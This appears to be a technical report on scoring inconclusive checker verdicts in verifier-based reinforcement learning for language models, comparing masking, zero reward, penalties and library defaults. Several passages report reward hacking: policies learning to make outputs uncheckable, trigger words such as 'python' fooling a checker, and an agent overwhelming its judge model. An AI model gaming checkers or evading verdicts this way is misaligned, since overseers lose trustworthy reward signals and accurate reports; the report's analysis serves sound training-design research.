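# How verifier-based training should score outputs the checker can neither confirm nor refute

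## Inconclusive verdicts and how training uses a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on scores from an automatic checker, such as a suite of unit tests, a proof assistant or a fact-checking program. The checker does not always reach a verdict. Suppose a model writes eight programs to solve one problem. Three pass the tests and three fail. The test server crashes on the seventh, and the eighth is still running when the time limit expires. Developers must decide how training should treat those last two programs, and leaving them out is only one option.

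### From a verdict to an update

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, trace the term RLVR to Tülu 3, a published recipe for training a model after its initial pretraining. They credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. The literature calls the model in training the policy and the checker the verifier. One training step goes like this:

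1. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt. Together they form a rollout group.
2. The verifier checks each output, either by comparing its final answer with a reference or by running it.
3. Each output receives a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. The training algorithm makes the better outputs in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The usual algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Older methods trained a second model to estimate how much reward a prompt ought to yield. GRPO takes that estimate from the group itself, and gives output *i* in a group of *G* the advantage

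$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *r* is the reward and std the standard deviation. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero.) The update then pushes up the probability of every token in an output with a positive advantage and pushes down the tokens of an output with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far one step can go.

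The six programs that got a verdict have a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each pass has an advantage of +1 and each fail has an advantage of −1. If only one of the six had passed, the mean would be 0.17 and the standard deviation 0.37. The pass would then have an advantage of about +2.2, and each fail about −0.4. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update.

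The seventh and eighth programs have no *r* to put into the formula. Any number the training system assigns them also shifts the mean, which changes the advantages of the six programs with conclusive test results.

### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

Most research on faulty checkers concerns wrong verdicts. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts (false positives) and ρ⁻ the share of right outputs that it rejects (false negatives). If errors are random, right outputs earn on average 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ more reward than wrong ones, compared with 1 under a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based answer matcher had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, for a reward gap of about 0.90. A language model acting as judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, for a gap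 of about 0.50.

False negatives can be common even when the checker runs without errors. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined tasks whose hidden tests wrongly rejected good patches. The researchers disabled the faulty assertions on 29 such tasks and re-ran the samples that had earned zero reward in training. Of 864 samples, 268 (31.0%) passed. The original runs had not crashed or timed out, and the training system had recorded them as ordinary failures.

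A missing verdict is easier to detect than a false positive, because a crash or timeout leaves a trace in the log. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the complete training record, including every output, reward and gradient, has the same distribution whether or not some accepted outputs are wrong. Detecting false positives therefore requires information from outside that record, such as an audit of some accepted outputs. But once the system replaces a missing verdict with a 0 or a 1, it is used in training as an ordinary score, which may be a false negative or a false positive.

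### Where inconclusive verdicts come from

Sometimes the checking system breaks. *iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on training a model to write hardware designs and GPU code, lists compiler crashes, GPU failures, dropped service requests and malformed payloads. On one hardware benchmark, the test program tried to open a missing input file before it reached the model's design. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, adds the case of a software repository that never finished building. It reports the setup failure explicitly instead of returning a reward of zero. A single bug can remove many episodes. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), a timing error in registering the model server removed about 20% of episodes from the affected batches, though these are not strictly missing verdicts because the episodes disappeared before grading.

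A second cause is a limit on time or length. A program may run too long, or the model may hit its token limit before it states an answer. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which cut off roughly 40% of responses at the start of training. The checker had no final answer to check, and the system scored these responses 0, including any that would have ended correctly.

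Other checkers can settle only one side of the question, even when they work as intended. Tests can show that a program is wrong, but passing them does not prove it right. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) builds its experiments on this gap by having a model label a Python function either "buggy", with an input on which the function fails, or "correct". Running the function on that input confirms or rejects a "buggy" answer, but no finite set of tests confirms a "correct" one. Proof assistants have the opposite limitation, since a proof confirms a claim but a failed search for a proof does not refute it. The claim may be false, the search may have stopped too soon, or the translation into formal language may be wrong.

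Fact-checking datasets have labels for cases where the search for evidence finds nothing. *Veri-R1* (2025) uses the labels "support", "refute" and "not enough info", and *From Verdict to Process* (2026) uses a dataset with a fourth label for conflicting evidence. The lookup can also fail for mundane reasons. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that one published reward fetched Wikipedia pages by title, so the factuality part of the reward carried no signal on free-form questions, which have no such title.

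Finally, there may be no reference answer, which is often the case as developers extend RLVR from mathematics and code to medicine, science and open-ended writing. According to Gupta and Joshi, the usual substitutes are the policy's own majority answer or a judge model that scores against a rubric. These always produce a number, so the data does not show that a real verdict was missing.

A rerun or more compute would resolve some of these cases but not others. A crashed server, for example, needs a restart. Proof search falls in between. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often their prover certified correct answers on MATH-500. It certified 87.6% with 16 attempts per problem and 91.1% with 64, which took twice as long. So some of the correct answers left uncertified after 16 attempts only needed more attempts. From here on, an output is called unverifiable if the available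 checker could not settle it even when working perfectly. For example, "this program is correct" is unverifiable for a checker that can only run tests.

### Whether the policy can change the rate

For training, the cause of an inconclusive verdict matters less than whether the policy can make such verdicts more or less frequent. This idea comes from work on wrong verdicts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors, which may depend on whether an output is correct but on nothing else about it, from systematic errors, which depend on other features of the output. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones. In one of the paper's arithmetic experiments, the checker accepted any output containing the word "python". The model learned to write code with made-up results, and its true accuracy fell to nearly zero.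 Random errors at moderate rates mostly slowed learning.

The same division applies to missing verdicts. If a server crashes regardless of what the model wrote, no change in the model's behaviour will produce more crashes. But the model's behaviour does affect how often responses hit the length limit. In the Skywork run, where a cut-off response scored 0, accuracy rose at first because fewer responses were cut off. Accuracy on complete responses began to rise only after about step 100. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead set the advantage of cut-off responses to zero, which removed the penalty for exceeding the limit. The larger the share of cut-off responses treated this way, the faster outputs grew and the closer to the limit their length settled. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) likewise found that a model gave more concise answers when overlong outputs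 received a negative reward than when training excluded them.

The direction varies, though. In *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training tricks for reasoning models, leaving out overlong responses lengthened outputs under a 20,000-token limit and shortened them under an 8,000-token limit. In all four of these sources, the scoring rule changes how many cases it will later have to handle.

Runtime errors can behave in the same way. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) trained an agent that acts by executing code. Fewer than five test episodes in 100 ended in a runtime error through rounds 11 to 20, but 63 to 69 did by rounds 24 to 32. Error messages stayed in the agent's history, and episodes that succeeded despite repeated errors still earned a positive advantage, so training reinforced the habits that led to errors. A small penalty per error, together with limits on runaway episodes, reduced the rate to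 14 in 100 by round 64. These episodes did receive a verdict, but if a system had counted every runtime error as "could not judge", its inconclusive rate would have risen more than tenfold because of the policy.

A policy can also disable the checker. In reinforcement learning experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the agent learned to insert strings of increasingly complex code into its actions. The strings overwhelmed the judge model, which passed outputs it should have failed. An extra check on style stopped the exploit.

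*iCoder-27B* therefore counts an output as "unjudged" only when the failure is on an explicit list of system failures and is reported over a channel that the model's output cannot reach. Every other execution failure counts against the model. Timeouts are hard to classify because an overloaded simulator and a design that loops forever can both cause them.

### Failing to decide and choosing to abstain

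An inconclusive verdict comes from the checker, whereas abstention is a model output such as "I don't know." Either can occur without the other. A model may confidently give an answer that no checker can confirm or refute, and it may output "I don't know" when asked for a sum that a checker could easily verify.

An abstention is easy to confuse with an unchecked claim, partly because the two are often rewarded alike. Bottman and Oblomkov give "I don't know" on a mathematics problem the same role as "correct" on a program, since both receive a fixed reward without any check. But "correct" is a claim that may be false, while an abstention makes no claim about the problem.

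Fact-checking adds a further confusion because "not enough info" can be either an answer to be graded or an inconclusive verdict. In *Veri-R1*, the model being trained is the fact-checker, and "not enough info" is one of its possible answers. Human annotators have labelled each claim, so that answer is right or wrong like any other, though it is the only label that earns full credit without the model finding the right evidence. When a finished fact-checker returns "not enough info" about another model's output, it is giving an inconclusive verdict.

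### Cheap proposals and expensive decisions

Strong checkers tend to be slow. One response is to pick a candidate answer by a faster method and run the slow checker only on that candidate. In Chen and colleagues' system, the policy answers each problem eight times, and only the most frequent answer goes to the proof assistant Lean. One model translates the problem and answer into a formal statement, a second checks that the translation is faithful, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove the statement. For a batch of 128 previously unseen problem-and-answer pairs, this adds about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise takes about 100. Checking every distinct answer would multiply the added time.

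The saving comes with many unsettled cases, and each stage adds some. The translation step produced a valid formal statement for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but for only 66.7% of problems from AIME 2025, a harder competition. The vote leaves more cases unsettled, because a wrong majority answer normally has no proof. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

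If the proof succeeds, it settles all eight outputs, since the problem has only one right answer. If it fails, the whole group is left without a verdict, because the candidate is neither proved nor refuted and the other answers haven't been checked. Scoring all eight as 0 would then produce no update, so *JURY-RL* substitutes another reward. Unsettled groups are concentrated on the hardest problems, where the policy has the most left to learn.

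### The possible credit rules

For the two unjudged programs among the eight, or for a whole group without a proof, a training system can choose among these rules:

- Masking: drop the output from the group's mean and standard deviation and from the loss.
- Zero advantage: keep the output in the group's statistics, but make no update from it.
- Zero reward: score it 0, the same as a fail.
- Full reward: score it 1, the same as a pass.
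- Neutral credit: pay a fixed amount between a fail and a pass, such as 0.5.
- Penalty: score it below a fail, such as −1.
- Fallback reward: score the whole group by some other signal when the main check settles nothing.
- Second verdict: retry the check, or send the output to a different checker.
- Paid abstention: pay the model for saying that it does not know, so that it has an alternative to an answer the checker may be unable to settle.

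## What zero reward, zero advantage and exclusion do to an update

Of the eight programs in the example, three passed, three failed, and two ended without a verdict. The table gives each output's advantage under five ways of treating those two. The advantages use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of outputs, n, rather than n − 1.

| Treatment of the two inconclusive outputs | Each pass | Each fail | Each inconclusive output |
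|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Penalty: −1 as an ordinary reward | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| Replacement by the mean of the judged outputs | +1.15 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Zero advantage: counted as 0 in the group's statistics, then no update | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Masking | +1 | −1 | no update |

Scoring the crash and the timeout 0 lowers the group mean from 0.5 to 0.375, which raises the advantage of each pass and makes that of each fail less negative. Two fifths of the group's total negative advantage then goes to programs that no test has shown to be wrong.

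Penalizing inconclusive outputs also weakens the penalty for fails. Two scores of −1 pull the mean down to 0.125, just above a fail's score of 0, so training barely discourages the refuted programs. With two passes, three fails and three inconclusive outputs, the mean would drop to −0.125 and each fail would have an advantage of +0.16, so training would make refuted programs more likely. This happens whenever the inconclusive outputs outnumber the passes. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) reports the same problem with a reward of −1 for overlong responses, and caps the advantage of any incorrect response at zero to prevent it.

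Replacing the missing reward with the mean inflates the advantages of the judged outputs. The mean stays at 0.5, but having two outputs exactly on it lowers the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.433, and dividing by this smaller number makes the judged outputs' advantages 15% larger. With *N* judged outputs in a group of *G*, their advantages are multiplied by √(*G*/*N*), so they would double if only two of eight outputs were judged. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model*, the paper behind iCoder-27B, give this inflation as a reason to mask instead.

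The size of the final update also depends on what the trainer divides the summed loss by. Yang and colleagues divide by the number of judged outputs. Mean replacement makes the advantages about 1.15 times as large as masking does, but a trainer that used it and divided by all eight outputs would make an update about 13% smaller, because 1.15/8 is less than 1/6.

Under the zero-advantage rule, the eight advantages sum to +1.55 instead of zero, so the step raises the combined probability of the judged outputs. Because probabilities must sum to one, the inconclusive outputs tend to become slightly less likely, even though their own advantages are zero.

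### The quantity each rule raises

These differences add up over many steps. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) showed that, with two outcomes, the choice of advantage determines which function of the success probability training maximizes. The derivation below is original to this report and extends their method to three outcomes.

For one prompt, let *p*, *f* and *u* be the probabilities that an output passes, fails or is inconclusive, so that *p* + *f* + *u* = 1. Assume large groups and advantages that subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. Write ∇*p* for the change in the model's parameters that increases *p* fastest, and likewise for *f* and *u*. If every output in a class has the same advantage *w*, that class contributes *w* times the gradient of its total probability to the expected update. The whole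 update is therefore

$$w_p\nabla p + w_f\nabla f + w_u\nabla u, \qquad \text{where } \nabla p+\nabla f+\nabla u=0.$$

If outputs the checker can't decide get zero reward, the mean reward is *p*, the probability of a confirmed right answer. The advantages are 1 − *p* for a pass and −*p* for everything else, so the expected update is ∇*p*, which raises *p*.

With neutral credit *c*, the mean is *m* = *p* + *cu*, and the advantages are 1 − *m*, −*m* and *c* − *m*. The sum is now ∇*p* + *c*∇*u*, so training raises *p* + *cu*. The same formula covers the penalty (*c* = −1) and full reward (*c* = 1). Full reward raises *p* + *u*, which is the same as lowering *f*, the probability of being refuted.

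Under masking, the mean is the pass rate among judged outputs, *q* = *p*/(*p* + *f*). The advantages are 1 − *q* for a pass, −*q* for a fail and nothing for an inconclusive output. Dividing by the share of judged outputs gives

$$\frac{(1-q)\nabla p - q\nabla f}{p+f} = \frac{f\nabla p - p\nabla f}{(p+f)^2} = \nabla\left(\frac{p}{p+f}\right).$$

Masking raises the pass rate among judged outputs. Substituting −∇*p* − ∇*u* for ∇*f* turns the numerator on the left into ∇*p* + *q*∇*u*. Masking therefore acts like neutral credit with *c* reset to the current *q* at every step.

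The zero-advantage rule uses *p* as its baseline, while masking uses *q*. The zero-advantage update is ∇*p* + *p*∇*u*, which points in the direction that increases *p*·e^*u*.

Large groups simplify the analysis but aren't required. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, in a group of *G* outputs, subtracting the group mean from an output's reward gives (*G* − 1)/*G* times the result of subtracting the mean reward of the other outputs. For the fixed-reward rules, a small group therefore shortens the expected step without changing its direction. The same holds for masking, with the number of judged outputs in place of *G*.

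### When becoming uncheckable pays

Suppose the model learns to turn some of its failing outputs into inconclusive ones, for example by writing programs that time out where they used to return a wrong result. The probability of failing, *f*, falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the probability of an inconclusive result, *u*, rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The probability of passing, *p*, stays at 0.3, so the model gives no more right answers than before.

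| Rule | Implied credit for an inconclusive output | Quantity raised | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 0 | *p* | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Penalty of −1 | −1 | *p* − *u* | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Neutral credit of 0.5 | 0.5 | *p* + 0.5*u* | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Zero advantage | *p* | *p*·e^*u* | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Masking | *p*/(*p* + *f*) | *p*/(*p* + *f*) | 0.375 | 0.50 |

Masking favors an inconclusive output over a failed one, even though it makes no update from the inconclusive output. An advantage of zero treats the output as if its reward equalled the current average, which is better than a fail. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) likens group-normalized training to natural selection, in which whatever scores above the group's average spreads. Training therefore tends to make outputs with a below-average chance of passing less common, but masking spares those that the checker can't judge.

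If a kind of answer passes with probability *a* when the checker reaches a verdict, its expected advantage under masking is *a* − *q*. If the model rewrites the answer so that the checker can never decide, the advantage becomes 0, which is an improvement whenever *a* is below *q*. With a neutral credit, the rewrite helps whenever *a* is below *c*, and under the zero-advantage rule, whenever *a* is below *p*. Under zero reward or a penalty, it never helps.

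The incentive to avoid a verdict changes during training because *q* changes. On a hard prompt where 5% of judged outputs pass, the model gains little from avoiding a verdict under masking, but a lot under a neutral credit of 0.5. On an easy prompt where 90% pass, masking gives the stronger incentive. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has a below-average expected reward, so under masking the model does better if the checker can neither confirm nor refute it.

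The masked objective, *p*/(*p* + *f*), can also be maximized by a policy that is rarely confirmed right. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever *f* is zero, so a policy with 1% confirmed right answers and 99% inconclusive ones scores as well as a policy that is always right. Ordinary rescaling does not have this flaw. Davis and Recht point out that training on *p*, on its logarithm or on another increasing function of it has the same ideal end point, a policy that always answers correctly, but the masked ratio is not a function of *p* alone. The zero-advantage rule also avoids the flaw, since *p*·e^*u* is largest at *p* = 1.

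All of this assumes that the model can influence whether a check is inconclusive. If a server crashes with probability *k* whatever the model wrote, and the model's true success rate is *a*, then training with zero reward increases (1 − *k*)*a*, while training with masking increases *a*. Both push the model in the same direction, but zero reward gives a smaller update on average and adds noise by lowering the probability of some correct answers that happened to hit a crash.

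### A test with cut-off responses

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* directly compares three of these rules in an experiment. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 16 responses per prompt and either gave cut-off responses zero reward, masked them or applied the zero-advantage rule.

The report also expresses the zero-reward objective as the probability of finishing within the limit times the accuracy of responses that finish. In the notation above, *p* = (1 − *u*)·*q*. The model can raise *p* by improving either factor, and the researchers tried masking to focus training on accuracy.

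Masking raised accuracy among finished responses, but the share of cut-off responses grew steadily and overall training accuracy fell, which the report calls "a form of reward hacking". With zero reward, accuracy among finished responses and the share of cut-off responses initially fell, while overall training accuracy rose. The results for zero advantage were between those two. This order matches the derivation, in which the implied credit for a cut-off response is 0 under zero reward, *p* under zero advantage and *q* under masking, and *p* is never larger than *q*.

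Masking can also reward a loss of right answers, which can explain the fall in overall accuracy even though the earlier example left *p* unchanged. Suppose one kind of long-winded answer makes up 0.2 of all outputs, and a quarter of those answers would pass. If the model lets all of them run past the limit, *p* falls from 0.3 to 0.25, *f* falls from 0.5 to 0.35 and *u* rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The pass rate among judged outputs rises from 0.375 to 0.417, even though the model gives fewer confirmed right answers.

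With a limit of 32,000 tokens, where few responses are cut off, all three versions had the same accuracy on AIME 2024, so the experiment doesn't show that masking made the model worse at mathematics. Masking brought no gain at that length either, and the researchers suggest that a smaller effective batch may be part of the reason, since more and more responses contributed nothing. Zero reward did shorten the model's responses. In the project's main run, which used it, the first training stage cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at comparable accuracy. The researchers left masking out of their final recipe.

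*PAEC* (2026) reports a similar pressure towards checkable outputs in training with a 3,072-token limit. At first, about a tenth of responses were cut off and could not earn a positive reward, but that share fell as training went on.

### Groups that produce no update

Zero reward, neutral credit, a penalty and masking all leave the model without an update when every output in a group is inconclusive. So a penalty cannot discourage inconclusive outputs on a prompt where the model produces nothing else. Only a signal that differs between the outputs, such as the substitute reward in *JURY-RL*, can produce an update in that case.

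When only one output in a group gets a verdict, its advantage depends heavily on the scoring rule. If one output passes and seven are inconclusive, masking leaves a single reward, which equals the mean. The pass then has an advantage of zero, and the trainer discards a confirmed right answer. Under zero reward, the pass has an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and each inconclusive output has −0.38.

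Now suppose the single verdict is a fail. Masking the seven inconclusive outputs again produces no update. Giving them zero reward also produces none, because all eight scores are then 0. Giving them a penalty of −1 gives the refuted output an advantage of +2.65. Giving them a neutral credit gives the refuted output an advantage of −2.65 and makes the inconclusive outputs more likely.

Groups without contrast are common even with a perfect checker. If each output passes with probability *p* and otherwise fails, all *G* outputs get the same verdict with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to the 215,608 problems in Big-Math, using another team's record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem in 64 attempts. With eight outputs per group, 44% of prompts would give no update. With 64 outputs, 17% would give none. 11.2% of the problems gave no contrast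 at any group size because the model had solved them in all 64 attempts or in none.

Masking adds to these losses because it needs at least one pass and one fail. Extending the formula to three outcomes gives a probability of no update of

$$(1-p)^G + (1-f)^G - u^G.$$

Suppose each output passes with probability *p* = 0.3, fails with probability *f* = 0.5 and is inconclusive with probability *u* = 0.2. With eight outputs per group, masking the inconclusive ones leaves 6.2% of groups without an update, compared with 5.8% under zero reward. If most of the failures become inconclusive, so that *f* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.6, the share stays at 5.8% under zero reward but rises to 47% under masking. Many of the groups that masking leaves without an update contain several confirmed right answers and no refuted ones. Zero reward still produces an update from these groups because it scores passes above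 inconclusive outputs, which partly teaches the model to write answers that the checker can settle.

One remedy, used by the training method DAPO, is to discard groups with equal rewards and sample new prompts or outputs in their place. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 very simple one-parameter "prompts", this approach learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Inconclusive verdicts make resampling less reliable. If the checker can't settle any answer to a prompt, sampling more answers will never produce unequal rewards, so the trainer needs a limit on retries.

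### What changes without the standard deviation

Some trainers use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the eight-program group, zero reward then gives a pass an advantage of +0.625 and gives fails and inconclusive outputs −0.375. The penalty gives +0.875 for a pass, −0.125 for a fail and −1.125 for an inconclusive output. Masking and mean replacement give identical advantages of +0.5 for a pass, −0.5 for a fail and 0 for an inconclusive output, because the inflation came entirely from dividing by the standard deviation.

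Omitting the division by the group's standard deviation also makes updates smaller, especially when nearly all outputs in a group succeed or nearly all fail. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the omission shrinks advantages by a factor of nearly 3 for one success in a group of eight, and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128.

For pass/fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation changes each prompt's weight. Davis and Recht show that GRPO then approximately maximizes the arcsine of √*p* instead of *p*, which gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. According to Bay and Yearick's figures, a gain in success rate on a prompt solved 5% of the time counts more than twice as much as the same gain on one solved half the time. In their simulation, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached a success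 rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

Under masking, the same calculation applies to *q* instead of *p*. A prompt with 1% passes, 1% fails and 98% inconclusive outputs has a *q* of 0.5, so the trainer weights it as a prompt of medium difficulty, whereas under zero reward it would count as extremely hard.

The choice may hardly matter in short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about a billion parameters for 80 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Dropping both standard-deviation and length normalization gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. The difference is about as large as the spread between random seeds.

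Dividing by the group's standard deviation matters more with a third reward level, because it can erase the size of a small credit. Suppose four outputs fail and get 0, while four are inconclusive and get a credit of only 0.05. With the division, the inconclusive outputs have an advantage of +1 and the fails −1, the same as if the inconclusive ones had passed. Without it, the advantages are ±0.025. A developer who sets a low credit to keep the incentive weak therefore gets a strong incentive anyway in every group without a pass, and those groups are most common on hard prompts.

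*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in the extreme case, a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so any credit between 0 and 1 has the same effect as any other. In larger groups, the paper finds a further distortion with no simple formula. For a reward that favoured diverse answers, this distortion moved the share at which training settled by up to 0.19. The objective *p* + *cu* is therefore a reliable guide to neutral credit only when the trainer leaves out the division, or when groups are large enough that nearly all contain all three outcomes.

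### Which rule a training library applies

Developers may be using one of these rules without choosing it. In TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, a reward function can return "None" for an output it cannot score. The *GRPO Trainer* documentation says that the trainer ignores these values. It describes this for mixed datasets, where one function scores mathematics, another scores code, and each returns "None" for the other's tasks.

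In a copy of Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* stored in April 2026, the trainer logs a warning if every reward function returns "None" for an output, then adds up the available rewards. The sum of no rewards is 0, and under the default setting that 0 enters the group's mean and standard deviation like any other score. An output whose only checker crashed therefore receives zero reward. An optional setting normalizes each reward function separately. It skips missing values when it computes the statistics and gives a fully unscored output an advantage of zero.

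TRL has a separate setting for cut-off responses. It removes them from the loss but keeps their rewards in the group's statistics, so it applies the zero-advantage rule rather than masking. The "overlong filtering" option in NVIDIA's training library NeMo RL does the same, according to NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*. The option is off by default.

Implementations also differ in smaller details. TRL and Yang and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of outputs. In the eight-program group, this lowers a passing program's advantage from +1.29 to +1.21 under zero reward, and from +1 to +0.91 under masking. NeMo RL divides the loss by the number of valid responses or tokens in the whole batch, not in each group. When it divides by responses, a prompt with two valid responses out of eight has a quarter of the weight of a prompt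 with eight valid ones.

The problem can also be hard to see in the logs. TRL records the fraction of outputs in groups where every reward is the same, and its documentation describes these groups as all correct or all incorrect. If missing scores are counted as 0, a group in which every check crashed looks the same in that figure as one in which every answer was wrong.

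## Counting an inconclusive check as a pass or as a failure

The simplest way to handle an inconclusive check is to count it as a pass or as a failure. Suppose a model can answer a kind of problem in three ways. The table assumes that every pass or fail verdict is correct and that right and wrong answers are equally likely to get one.

| Way of answering | Chance of being right | Chance of a verdict | Average reward if inconclusive counts as a failure | Average reward if inconclusive counts as a pass |
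|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate method | 80% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Plain method | 60% | 90% | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Evasive answer | 10% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

When inconclusive checks count as failures, the plain method scores highest, even though the elaborate method is right more often. Counting them as passes gives the highest score to the evasive answer, which is nearly always wrong.

Common checkers already count inconclusive checks as either passes or failures. In training, a program gets a reward of 1 if the tests find no bug, although this doesn't prove the program correct. An answer gets a reward of 0 if a rule-based matcher can't show that it equals the reference, although the matcher often hasn't shown that the two differ. Research on wrong verdicts is therefore partly about inconclusive checks, even though few experiments study crashes and timeouts separately.

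### How much signal each default leaves

Gupta and Joshi use J for 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, known in statistics as Youden's index. It is the average reward gap between right and wrong outputs under random errors. The average reward also includes ρ⁺ for right and wrong outputs alike, but subtracting the group mean removes that part, so J sets the strength of the remaining signal. When J is 0 there is no signal, and when J is below 0 training makes wrong outputs more likely.

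Let *k*ᴿ be the share of right outputs that get no verdict and *k*ᵂ the share of wrong ones. If the checker makes no other errors, counting inconclusive checks as failures gives J = 1 − *k*ᴿ, and counting them as passes gives J = 1 − *k*ᵂ. The better default is therefore failure if wrong outputs go undecided more often than right ones, and pass if right ones do. The *JURY-RL* prover certified 87.6% of correct answers on MATH-500 and normally finds no proof for wrong ones, so counting a missing proof as a failure gives a J of about 0.88, while counting it as a pass gives a J near 0. For software tests, passing is the better default, because counting "no bug found" as a failure would give every program a reward of 0.

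*VerifierBench* (2026), which evaluates checkers that language models write for agent tasks, includes a small example. On one software task, a checker written by the model Kimi K3 judged nine of 15 test cases correctly and timed out on the other six, of which one should have passed and five should have failed. Scoring the timeouts as failures would make 14 of the 15 results correct, compared with 10 if they were scored as passes.

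*Rate or Fate?* reports an experiment that amounts to a test of the two defaults under random crashes. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and changed the test verdicts at random. In one setting, the checker rejected 70% of correct programs and made no other errors, which is equivalent to crashing on a random 70% of outputs and counting each crash as a failure. In another, it accepted 70% of incorrect programs and made no other errors, which is equivalent to counting the same crashes as passes. J, the share of correct programs accepted minus the share of incorrect programs accepted, is 0.3 in both settings. Over five runs per setting, accuracy on held-out problems averaged 16.0% in the setting equivalent to counting crashes as failures and 14.6% in the one equivalent to counting them as passes, compared with 20.8% under correct rewards and about 12.8% before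 training.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain the gap. The advantage formula implies that, with groups of eight, counting crashes as failures rather than passes makes the expected update about a quarter larger on a problem the model solves 13% of the time. If the model solves the problem 90% of the time, the update is about a quarter larger when crashes count as passes. Most problems in this experiment were hard for the model.

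Tolerance for random errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%.

### Passes that the model can learn to trigger

J describes errors that don't depend on what the model wrote. Egashira and colleagues compared these errors with ones the model could learn to cause or avoid. They trained two models, Qwen and OLMo, on sums such as "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756" for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four answers to each. Because the problems had exact answers, the researchers could add errors to the checker and still measure true accuracy. The table gives each trained model's chance of a right answer on a single attempt (pass@1). Before training, pass@1 was 20.6%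 for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

| Behaviour of the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
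| Rejects right answers that lack that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |

The two trigger words had different effects because the model answered differently when it used them. When it opened with "Certainly", it then solved the problem normally. Once nearly every answer contained the word, all the rewards were equal and learning plateaued. Answers that used the word "python" included invented results, so training rewarded a way of answering that was usually wrong.

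The researchers then tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. The outcome depended mostly on how common a phrase was before training and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Answers containing "reason step by" or "let me verify" were slightly worse than average. Accuracy ended at 2% with "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers, and at 89% with "let me verify", which appeared in 5.9%.

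A trigger also has to work often enough for a model to learn to exploit it. When "python" produced a pass 80% of the time, Qwen started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the model did not exploit the word and learned almost normally. This is probably because a wrong answer with the word received an average reward of 0.5 and a right answer received 1, so trying to solve the problem was better rewarded once the model could succeed more than half the time. But 50% is not a safe limit, because on problems that a model solves 5% of the time, the same trigger would bring ten times the average reward of trying to solve them.

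These results apply to inconclusive checks by analogy, since the checker always returned a verdict. But programs that never finish are usually wrong, and counting one as a pass gives it the same reward as a wrong answer containing "python". The model can learn this from repeated reward feedback without seeing the checker's code, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out.

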